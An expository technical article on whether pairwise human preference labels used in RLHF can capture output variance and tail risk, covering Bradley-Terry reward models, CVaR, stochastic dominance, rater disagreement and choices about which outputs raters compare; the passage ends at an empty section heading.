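# Can pairwise human preference labels capture variance and tail risk in model behaviour?

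## Preference labels, reward models and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly large language models, on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Usually, a person (the rater) reads two outputs for the same prompt and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of labels, fit a second model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the second model predicts raters will prefer. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in November 2026) treats it as one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

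A preference label compares two outputs, but the model that produced them may produce millions more. Some of what a developer most needs to know is about those outputs as a whole: how much their quality varies, how often one is terrible, and how bad the terrible ones are. Pairwise labels do not obviously carry this information. Working out where they might requires concepts from RLHF and the study of financial risk.

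### From a pair of outputs to a trained policy

A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each of a huge number of possible outputs y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Two samples from the policy on the same prompt will usually differ, so a labeller can compare them.

Preference training starts from a policy that can already follow instructions, normally because developers have fine-tuned it on human-written answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from a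 different model, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The label records the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not whether the rater found the choice close or obvious.

Raters sometimes rank more than two outputs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but these pairs are far from independent.

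The developers next fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). In practice this is a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that returns a score. Something has to connect scores to labels, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, it is preferred 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. With a gap of 10 points, the lower-scoring response is preferred about once in 22,000 comparisons. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable under this formula.

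Only differences between scores enter the formula. If someone added 50 to the score of every output for a given prompt, no predicted preference would change, so nobody could tell from any number of labels whether the 50 belongs there. A score of −200 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other outputs. The InstructGPT researchers set a zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

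With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own outputs. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the fine-tuned model that training began with. The number β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is trustworthy only on outputs resembling the ones raters compared, and a policy with no such restraint can drift towards outputs that score well for bad reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason: the penalty preserves diversity and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

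The first term is a mean, so it does not distinguish a rare disaster from a slight general decline. If one output in a hundred scores −200 instead of 0, the term falls by 2, just as it would if every output scored 2 points lower.

Under the best possible policy for this objective, each output's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, if one output scores 2 points below another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 7.4 times smaller than under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rewrites the score gap between two outputs in terms of how far training has raised or lowered each one's probability relative to the reference policy, which lets developers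 fit the policy itself to the labels. DPO's single loss function still includes the Bradley-Terry assumption and the KL penalty.

### Policy spread, rater disagreement and model uncertainty

Papers on RLHF use the word "variance" for at least three different things, and switching between them without saying so causes much confusion. An invented prompt, "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", illustrates them all.

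Suppose a developer samples the policy a thousand times on this prompt. In 990 cases, the answer is that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these tablets, so the user should ask a pharmacist. In the other ten, the answer is that there is no problem. Policy spread is the variation in quality across those thousand answers. It is a property of the policy and would exist even if nobody rated the answers.

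If twenty raters compare just one of the cautious answers with a shorter, breezier one, twelve might prefer the cautious answer while eight find it evasive. This is rater disagreement. More raters would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but would not remove it. Disagreement is large in practice, with the InstructGPT labellers agreeing with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, raters who each picked the more popular output about 84% of the time would agree at that rate.

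Finally, the reward model's score for that same cautious answer can itself be uncertain. If the training labels included very few questions about medicines, a reward model trained on one batch of labels might score the answer 1, and a reward model trained on another batch might score it 3. This is model uncertainty, and it comes from limited data. Developers can estimate it by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ, and collecting more labels on similar prompts should reduce it.

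Raters disagree for several reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is absent from the reward model's input. Raters differ in their values and circumstances, and their choices are noisy. Developers also merge datasets in which raters judged by different criteria, such as helpfulness in one and harmlessness in another. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families, and most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly and the poorer students lose a great deal, but the size of that loss does not affect the training. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved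 that a standard reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks outputs by how often each one wins on average rather than by its average value to the people concerned.

A single Bradley-Terry score cannot represent disagreement among raters separately from the strength of their preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe that a reward model fitted to split votes can express the split only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. The 60–40 vote above corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, whether all twenty raters were nearly indifferent or twelve felt strongly one way and eight strongly the other. Some reward models keep this information by predicting a distribution of scores for each output. But the "variance" in the paper's title is the variance of people's valuations of one output. A developer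 with a perfect estimate of it for every answer about ibuprofen would still have to look across a thousand answers to learn that ten of them are dangerous.

### Steady, Risky and the measures of a tail

Two hypothetical policies, Steady and Risky, illustrate the measures. For a given prompt, Steady always produces an output that scores 1. Risky produces an output that scores 2 with probability 0.99 and one that scores −200 with probability 0.01. Higher scores are better, and they represent the true quality of the outputs, not a reward model's estimate of it.

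Steady's mean score is 1. Risky's is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−200) = −0.02, so Steady is better on average. But if the bad output scored −90 instead of −200, Risky would have the higher mean, at 1.08.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Both are zero for Steady. Risky's two scores are 202 apart, so its variance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 202², or about 404, and its standard deviation is about 20. The standard deviation shows that Risky's scores vary, but it treats good and bad surprises alike. A policy that scored −2 99% of the time and +200 the other 1% would have the same standard deviation as Risky, even though its rare outcome would not be a safety problem.

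A quantile describes one point in the distribution. The 5% quantile is the lowest score such that at least 5% of outputs are at or below it. For Steady it is 1. For Risky it is 2, because only 1% of the outputs are bad and the 5% mark falls among the good ones. Risky therefore looks like the safer policy on this measure, and its 5% quantile would still be 2 if its bad output scored −2 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, criticised value at risk, the quantile-based measure that banks then relied on, because it marks where the worst cases begin but does not measure how bad they are.

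Their remedy was to average over the worst cases. The result goes by several names, among them expected shortfall and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved to be the same quantity. To estimate it from a sample, sort the scores and average the lowest 5%. Risky's worst 5% consists of the 1% of outputs at −200 together with another 4% at 2, so its CVaR is

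(0.01 × (−200) + 0.04 × 2) / 0.05 = −38.4

Steady's CVaR is 1. Risky's CVaR depends heavily on the percentage chosen. At 1% it is −200, and at 100% it is the mean, −0.02.

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the quantile, which works for a smooth distribution but gives the wrong value when many outputs tie at the quantile. Risky's 5% quantile is 2 and all its outputs score 2 or less, so this definition gives the overall mean of −0.02 instead of −38.4. CVaR can be calculated correctly in such cases by finding the threshold η that maximises η − (average shortfall below η)/0.05. For Risky the best threshold is 2 and the average shortfall is 0.01 × 202 = 2.02, which gives 2 − 2.02/0.05 = −38.4. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state the first definition but train with the threshold form.

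The last measure compares whole distributions. One policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as good at every quantile. Equivalently, for any threshold, the dominating policy is no more likely to score below it. A policy that always scored 2 would dominate both Steady and Risky. Neither Steady nor Risky dominates the other, since Risky is far worse in the bottom 1% and slightly better everywhere else. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, count it as a practical drawback that dominance is only a partial order and leaves many pairs of policies incomparable. An advantage for preference data is that dominance depends on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them. Stretching or squeezing the scale therefore changes the mean, the variance and CVaR but not dominance.

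### Conventions for CVaR

From here on, CVaR at 5% means the average score of the worst 5% of outputs. Higher scores are better, so a safer policy has a higher CVaR. Liu, Wu and colleagues use this convention, but other papers use different ones, and readers comparing them can easily get the sign or the percentage the wrong way round.

Finance papers usually work with losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, choose a confidence level, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and average the losses beyond it. Their 0.95 refers to the worst 5%, and Risky's figure becomes a loss of +38.4. Chittepu and colleagues work with costs, where a higher number means more harm, so the dangerous tail is the upper one. The convention can change even within a single paper. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, introduce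 CVaR as the expected cost above a quantile α and later define it formally as the expected return below a quantile.

Liu, Wu and colleagues compute CVaR for each prompt separately and then average over prompts, whereas Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs from all prompts into one distribution. If a policy always scores −200 on one prompt in a hundred and always scores 2 on the rest, its scores have no spread within any prompt, and its average CVaR at 5% is −0.02. When the prompts are pooled, its CVaR at 5% is −38.4. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different risks, and the pooled figure is the better one for a developer worried about one badly handled topic. Steady and Risky respond to a single prompt, so the two figures are the same for them.

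### What a comparison of Steady with Risky records

Steady is the better policy by both mean and CVaR. An ideal rater who sees one output from each policy always picks the better output. In 99% of comparisons, Risky's output scores 2 and Steady's scores 1, so the rater prefers Risky. In the remaining 1%, the rater prefers Steady, and Risky's disaster is recorded as one lost comparison, just as it would be if Risky's output had scored 0. Even a noisy rater who followed the Bradley-Terry formula would choose Risky about 72% of the time.

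Preference labels may still be useful for judging tails. Developers normally use them to score individual outputs rather than training on which policy won. A developer with accurate scores could sample Risky ten thousand times, score the outputs, and calculate its CVaR directly. Ordinary training might not need this calculation. If the reward model scored the bad output 202 points below the good one, then with β = 1 the ideal policy would cut the odds of producing the bad output by a factor of e^202, or about 5 × 10^87.

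The difficulty is getting that score. Labels that record only winners may not determine how far a terrible output falls below the others, and raters may not see such an output at all, since two draws from Risky both miss the failure 98% of the time. We start with what an unlimited supply of labels could determine, because no method of collecting them can do better than that. We then cover the practical choices in the order a developer meets them: which outputs to show raters, how to allow for what raters overlook, and how to fit a reward model that predicts more than a single number. Finally, we turn to the policy and discuss how ordinary preference training affects the variety of its outputs, which methods train on the worst outputs or constrain the distribution of harm, and how to check the tail of the finished policy.

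## What single-output labels determine about a whole policy

The developer can sample the policy at will, so preference labels do not have to describe its distribution. Disasters will occur in a large sample about as often as in use. The developer still needs a value for each output, which a reward model supplies. If the reward model scored every output correctly, ten thousand samples from Risky would give an estimate of its CVaR at 5% with a standard error of about 4.

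Theory supports this up to a point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain consistent with unlimited data of a given kind. Comparisons determine every output's score up to an added constant if the rater's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the developer knows how noisy the rater is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that such comparisons completely determine the best policy, provided the rater observes everything that matters.

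The added constant cancels when a developer compares two policies on one prompt, but it can differ between prompts. This is a problem when a developer pools prompts before calculating CVaR, because the constants partly determine whether the bottom 5% consists of bad medical answers or bad limericks.

The case that pairwise labels can capture variance and tail risk rests on three conditions. The scores must be cardinal, meaning they show how far apart outputs are and not only their order. The labels must cover bad outputs well enough for the reward model to score them correctly. And the harm must lie in single outputs, not in a pattern across them. For example, a policy that writes slightly warmer reference letters for men than for women might never write a letter that a rater would object to, so catching it would require comparing sets of letters. Coverage depends on which outputs developers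 show to raters. Whether the scores can be cardinal depends on what information a label records, and more labels of the same kind may not help.

### A milder failure with the same labels

If Risky's failure scored −10 or −2 instead of −200, raters who always pick the better output would produce the same labels. Risky's usual output would still beat Steady's, and Steady's would still beat the failure.

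| Measure | Steady | Risky, failure at −200 | Risky, failure at −10 | Risky, failure at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −0.02 | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of worst 50% | 1 | −2.04 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| Average of worst 5% | 1 | −38.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of outputs below 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the failure is valued at −10, Risky overtakes Steady on the mean and on the average of the worst half. If it is valued at −2, Risky also overtakes Steady on the worst 5%. A developer could not determine which of these cases is real with any method that uses only the order of outputs.

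The quantile and the share of outputs below 1 stay the same throughout. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves quantile comparisons and first-order dominance. Each policy's 5% quantile moves to its rescaled value, so the policy that was ahead stays ahead. The mean, the variance and CVaR are all averages that depend on the distances between scores, so the same rescaling can change how policies compare on them.

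Labels can therefore measure how often a policy fails even where they cannot measure how badly. A developer could choose one barely acceptable answer and ask accurate raters to compare it with many samples from the policy. The share of samples that lose estimates the probability that the policy produces an output worse than that answer, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how much worse each sample is.

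A developer could also restrict training to changes that are improvements however far apart the outputs are on a rater's scale. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to define dominance in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*. Given a rater's ranking, one policy dominates another if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that ranking. Moving probability from output A to output B always meets this standard if every rater ranks B at least as high as A. Shifting probability from Risky's disaster to its good output is therefore an improvement however bad the disaster is.

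They tested a training method based on this idea on a simulated robot finding its way to a goal. Two simulated rankers both preferred short routes, and one also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. To measure dominance, they took 100 routes from the trained policy and 100 from the initial one, and counted how many they could pair off so that the ranker preferred the trained policy's route in each pair. Their method reached 100% for one ranker and 98.8% for the other. A rival method that trains on win rates reached 100% and 41.0%. For the ranker on which both methods reached 100%, the rival won 96.6% of random pairings and the dominance method only 69.2%, so the win rate was a poor guide to dominance. The test was small and simple, but the principle doesn't depend on it.

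Dominance cannot settle choices that involve a trade-off, such as the one between Steady and Risky. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can make such trade-offs reliably from order alone. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' preference datasets are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

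Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the possible loss. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and later training as learning which strategy to use for each query. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there are true values for which the result falls short of the best achievable policy by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. In their small example, the strategy with the highest total value never ranks first on any single query, so training based on rankings does not select it. They expect the damage to fall mainly on robust strategies, such as double-checking reasoning steps that turn out to have been fine. Steady is a strategy of this kind, since it is usually a little worse than Risky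 but never disastrous. The theorem covers the worst case and does not estimate the loss in a typical training run.

### Distances from inconsistent choices

The Bradley-Terry model infers how far apart two outputs are in value from how inconsistently raters choose between them. A perfectly consistent rater would reveal less, because they would always choose the better output, whether the gap was small or large. Skalse and colleagues proved that error-free comparisons give only ordinal information and that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise give distances as well. They warn that the result about distances relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data.

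When two outputs differ greatly in value, labels are reversed so rarely that they reveal little about the size of the gap. Steady's output is 11 points above a failure at −10, which implies about one reversed label in 60,000. With the failure at −200, the gap is 201 points and the model implies about one reversal in 2 × 10^87. If a developer collected 10,000 comparisons of this one pair, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no reversals with the failure at −10, and there would almost certainly be none with the failure at −200, so the labels would barely distinguish the two cases. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair.

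When an output loses every comparison, the labels set no lower limit on its score, because lowering the score further always makes the recorded labels slightly more probable. Its final score depends on when the developers stop training, how heavily they penalise extreme scores, and how the network generalises from other outputs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every output wins at least once against every other, which guarantees that best-fitting scores exist.

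Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects remove noise from the labels before fitting a model, by taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winner. This treats a 51–49 vote the same as a 99–1 vote. In the idealised case, a reward model fitted to such labels ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majority contests each one wins.

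Even when labels are very noisy, the noise reflects how easily raters can tell two outputs apart, which need not match how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum consider two pairs of outputs. One pair is an answer with and without an obvious spelling error, and the other is accurate health information and dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better output nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same size.

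Rater noise can also vary from prompt to prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that binary choices then determine only the ratio of the score gap to the prompt's noise level. Raters would choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time with a gap of 2 on a clear prompt, and also with a gap of 20 on a prompt where they are ten times noisier. A developer who assumes the same noise on every prompt would estimate the same gap for both.

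### Chains of intermediate outputs

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, pairwise labels can in principle recover how bad an extreme output is. Score gaps add up, so nobody needs to compare an acceptable answer directly with a disaster. The developer could line up answers of steadily falling quality, each about 2 points worse than the one before, so that raters prefer the better of two neighbouring answers 88% of the time. About 100 such steps lead from Steady's output down to −200. With 1,000 labels per step, random errors would partly cancel, and the estimated total gap would have a standard error of about 1 point. This would take 100,000 labels for one disaster on one prompt, though a reward model that generalised well could spread those labels over many prompts.

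Chaining comparisons works only if every preference in the chain is moderate. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. They prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C only 2% of the time. Suppose two reward models both learn the 2% correctly, but one learns 98.01% for A over B and the other learns 99.99%. Each is off by about one percentage point, yet the first predicts that A beats C 50% of the time and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the latter figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) The predictions differ so much because the gap between the scores of A and B is 3.9 in the first model and 9.2 in the second.

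They then tested for the same effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. No examples compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of these swings did not occur where the theory predicts, and the researchers suspect biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation. They conclude that developers must either accept the fragility or weaken near-certain preferences. Neither option is attractive for measuring tails, because raters almost always prefer another output to a disastrous one, and weakening that preference pulls the disaster's score up towards the rest.

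Some disasters may have no intermediate versions to build a chain from. Even a chain that fits the formula perfectly can measure the wrong thing. Suppose raters prefer an answer with one fewer misspelt word 88% of the time, however many misspellings there already are. Adding up the links then puts an answer with 100 misspelt words 200 points below a clean one, roughly level with Risky's disaster.

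### Choice noise and attitudes to risk

If distances between scores shouldn't come from distinguishability, something else has to determine whether a disaster is worth −200 or −10. Expected-utility theory, in the form John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in 1944, gets these distances from choices between lotteries. Suppose a rater can choose either Steady's output for certain or a lottery that gives the disaster with probability p and Risky's good output otherwise. With Steady's output fixed at 1 and Risky's good output at 2, the disaster's score is 2 − 1/p, where p is the probability at which the rater is indifferent. A rater who is indifferent at p = 1/202, about 0.5%, places the disaster at −200, while one who is indifferent at p = 1/12, about 8%, places it at −10. Risky fails 1% of the time, so the first rater should prefer Steady and the second should prefer Risky, even though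 the two could give identical labels on every pair of single outputs.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove this with a gamble. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that loses 10 half the time and wins some positive amount otherwise. The outcomes always rank in the order win, safe, loss, but the risky action is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. Even unlimited error-free preferences between outcomes cannot distinguish these cases. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries can, because these choices determine the value of every outcome up to an added constant and a choice of unit. On a single prompt, that is enough to tell which policy has the higher mean or CVaR.

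Noise in raters' choices is distinct from their attitude to risk. Tired raters make more mistakes than rested ones, which shrinks every fitted gap, but they aren't necessarily more willing to gamble with somebody's health. Bradley-Terry gaps would match lottery distances only if raters' error rates tracked their willingness to take risks, and expected-utility theory gives no reason to expect that.

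Knox and colleagues propose modelling raters as judging the quality of decisions and not just their outcomes. Under this model, a rater who knew that an answer came from Risky, and thought using Risky was a mistake, would mark down even its good answers. But a rater who sees one answer to one prompt cannot know that the policy behind it fails 1% of the time.

Ordinary preference collection does not ask raters to choose between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum tried an easier way to measure how much better one answer is than another. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than giving ordinary labels. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which model they preferred. In 90% of cases,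 training on the stated amounts selected a model that the labeller considered at least as good as the alternative, compared with 83% for training on ordinary labels.

This is decent evidence that people can report how much a difference matters, but weaker evidence about tail risk. The payments were hypothetical, and the paper's example of a high one is for replacing the broken response "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures. It is harder to tell whether people put sensible prices on avoiding dangerous advice, especially advice they may not recognise as dangerous.

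A developer who had scores based on lotteries might not need CVaR. The −200 would already include how strongly the rater wants to avoid the disaster, and under expected-utility theory the developer would then compare policies by their mean scores. Using CVaR with such scores would add more caution than the rater's choices support. The case for CVaR is stronger when the scores come from another source or the developer doubts them.

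### What a mixed group of raters hides

The discussion so far has assumed that raters agree about which output is better. Gölz and colleagues study how disagreement affects average utility. They measure a training method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility across users to the average utility the method delivers. Each user assigns each output a utility between 0 and 1. Users choose between outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in utility, so a larger k means more consistent choices.

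Labels recover a single user's utilities up to a constant if that user answers the same questions many times. But if each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2, even with unlimited users.

An example shows why. Suppose k = 10 and one user in 21 values output A at 1 and every other output at 0. The other 20 value A at 0 and every other output at 0.01. A's average utility is five times that of any alternative. But when users compare A with an alternative, the one user's near-certain vote for A offsets the other 20 users' slight preference for the alternative, and A wins almost exactly half the time. The alternatives also tie with one another. Every label is effectively a coin flip, so no amount of data would show that A has the highest average utility.

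This is disagreement among raters, not spread in the policy's outputs, but it still makes estimates of tail risk unreliable. If one user in 21 will be seriously harmed by any answer except A, the reward model still gives the other answers the same score as A, so a developer who samples the policy won't see the harm in the scores.

Distortion also depends on the training method. Ordinary reward-model training has a distortion of at least about k when k is large, and this can grow exponentially with k if the policy also has to stay close to a reference policy. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy, achieves the minimum distortion of about k/2.

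When each user gives several labels, the impossibility result covers only methods that meet a common voting-theory condition, because a method might be able to identify minority users from patterns in each person's answers. Developers therefore have a good reason to record who gave each label.

### Why a win rate can favour the worse tail

Developers often compare policies by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a random output of one policy beats a random output of the other. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that this is the only evaluation that preference data support without further assumptions. They impose two conditions. If each policy always gives one fixed output, a policy's score must rise with the probability that raters prefer its output. If a policy is a mixture of two others, its score must be the average of theirs, weighted in the same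 proportions. The only evaluations that satisfy both conditions are win rates, including versions that first apply an increasing function to the preference probabilities. Average reward is one of these versions when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Variance and CVaR fail the condition on mixtures. Risky is a mixture of a policy that always scores 2, with weight 0.99, and a policy that always scores −200, with weight 0.01. Both component policies have zero variance, but Risky's variance is about 404. The weighted average of their 5% CVaRs is −0.02, but Risky's 5% CVaR is −38.4. The theorem therefore excludes measures of spread and tail risk by assumption, so it is not an argument against caring about them. It does imply that a developer who wants CVaR must add assumptions about distances that the labels do not contain.

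The ordinary win rate cannot reflect severity, because each comparison contributes at most one win or one loss. Outputs that occur with probability p can lower the win rate by at most p, however bad they are, but they can lower the mean by any amount.

Suppose an update improves a policy's ordinary outputs, so that they beat the old policy's outputs a fraction w of the time. The update also introduces failures with probability p, and these lose every comparison. The new policy's win rate against the old one is

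(1 − p) × w

which is above 50% whenever p is less than 1 − 1/(2w). If w is 60%, the new policy still comes out ahead with a failure rate of 16%. Even if w is only 51%, a 1% failure rate leaves it with a win rate of 50.5%. The severity of the failures does not appear in the formula.

The new policy cannot dominate the old one if its win rate is below 50%, counting ties as half a win, but a win rate above 50% does not establish dominance.

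## Choosing which outputs raters see and compare

Developers usually show raters random pairs, which are two ordinary samples for the same prompt. They can cover bad outputs better with enriched pairs, which deliberately include failures. In a set comparison, raters judge two groups of outputs, each drawn from one policy. With described policies, raters see an example of a failure and a statement of how often it happens, such as "this model fails this way once in 1,000 uses."

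The table shows what 100,000 labels of each kind would contain if the policy fails once in 10,000 outputs.

| Design | Outputs the rater reads per label | Labels that involve a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2 | about 20 |
| Enriched pairs, with a failure in one pair in ten | 2 | 10,000 |
| Comparisons of two random sets of five | 10 | about 100 |
| Described policies | 2, plus a failure rate | 100,000 |

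Sets do better than random pairs here only because the rater reads five times as much. Per output read, failures are equally rare.

### Random pairs

The 100,000 random pairs contain 200,000 outputs, of which about 20 are failures. Two failures are almost never paired together, so each one produces a single lost comparison. A reward model could get all 20 labels wrong and its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. If the failures were of ten different kinds, the model would have about two examples of each to learn from.

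In randomly chosen pairs, failures turn up as often as they would in use. If a developer could identify 20 failures, they could estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 22% of that rate. But ordinary preference labels don't show which 20 of the 100,000 losing outputs were terrible. A developer could fix this with little extra work by asking raters to tick a box whenever either output is unacceptable.

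### Enriched pairs

Developers can find more failures by writing prompts that provoke them, searching a large sample with an automatic filter, or paying people to write examples. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a version of this approach, with labels on single outputs, to train a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets injured. They picked story openings likely to lead to injuries, and 10% of the 166,210 snippets in their initial training data contained an injury. Contractors then wrote snippets meant to evade the classifier. Injuries appeared in 46% of the 1,492 training snippets they wrote unaided and in 62% of the 4,904 they wrote with a tool that suggested word changes. The rate was 2.4% in a separate test set of 100,033 snippets without adversarial examples.

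Finding failures this way takes time, but less than waiting for rare failures to occur. Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to produce an injury that the first classifier missed, or 13 minutes with the tool. Against a classifier trained on their earlier attempts, they needed 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. A rater who read random outputs at ten seconds each would find a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every 28 hours.

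In the ideal case, enrichment does not distort the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater shown A and B prefers A, and that probability does not depend on how often the developer shows the pair. Showing the pair a thousand times more often gives a more precise estimate of the same gap between their scores.

But enrichment removes information about how often failures occur. If half the pairs contain a failure, the policy might fail once in ten uses or once in ten million. The developer has to measure the rate separately, on plain samples from the policy, and combine it with the scores. For Risky, the −200 would have to come from the labels and the 1% from the plain samples. A developer who calculated CVaR at 5% from an enriched dataset in which 10% of outputs were failures would get −200 instead of −38.4. Training also changes how often a policy fails, so the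 developer must measure the rate again for each new policy, but can reuse the labels as long as the failures look similar.

A developer who knows how each output entered the dataset can sometimes recover the failure rate. Suppose they sample a million outputs and a filter flags 10,000 of them. Raters read all the flagged outputs and find 80 failures. They also read 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs and find one failure. Each output in that second group represents 99 unflagged outputs, so the estimate is 80 + 99 = 179 failures per million, and more than half of it comes from a single output.

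Enriching the data with failures can distort the scores when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result implies that an output's score then depends on how often it beats the other outputs in the data, and the added failures give every acceptable output some easy wins.

Choosing pairs by quality distorts score gaps more directly. A common way to build preference data is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N outputs, takes the best one as the winner and pairs it with a weaker one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs if the choice of the best output is always correct. When the losing output is an independent random draw, the reward model learns the correct ranking, but the gaps depend on N and on the pool of outputs. In a large pool without ties, their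 result puts the gap between outputs A and B at roughly

(N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

where F is the share of the pool that an output equals or beats. Take an acceptable answer at the 50% mark and a harmful one at the 1% mark. The gap is 3.9 with N = 2 and 11.7 with N = 4. If the developer adds failures to the pool, so that the harmful answer now beats 10% of it while the acceptable one stays at 50%, the gap with N = 4 shrinks to 4.8. The harmful answer is just as harmful in all three cases. The gap measures how many outputs lie between the two answers, so it shouldn't go into a CVaR calculation.

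For ranking, though, a better mix of responses helps. Pukdee and colleagues varied the mix on a safety dataset, with N = 4. Adding more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy most, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They attribute this to mediocre responses that fall between harmful and acceptable ones and widen the learned gap between the two. This is a reason to add flawed but harmless answers to the data as well as disastrous ones.

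They also recommend a larger N when labels are scarce. In one experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. An existing reward model chose the winners, so nobody had to read 16 responses. A person using pairwise knockout would need 15 comparisons to find the best of 16. (The paper gives the number of comparisons as log₂ N, which is actually the number of rounds.) At 15 comparisons per pair, the smaller dataset would take over 30,000 judgements, nearly four times as many as the larger one.

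### Set comparisons

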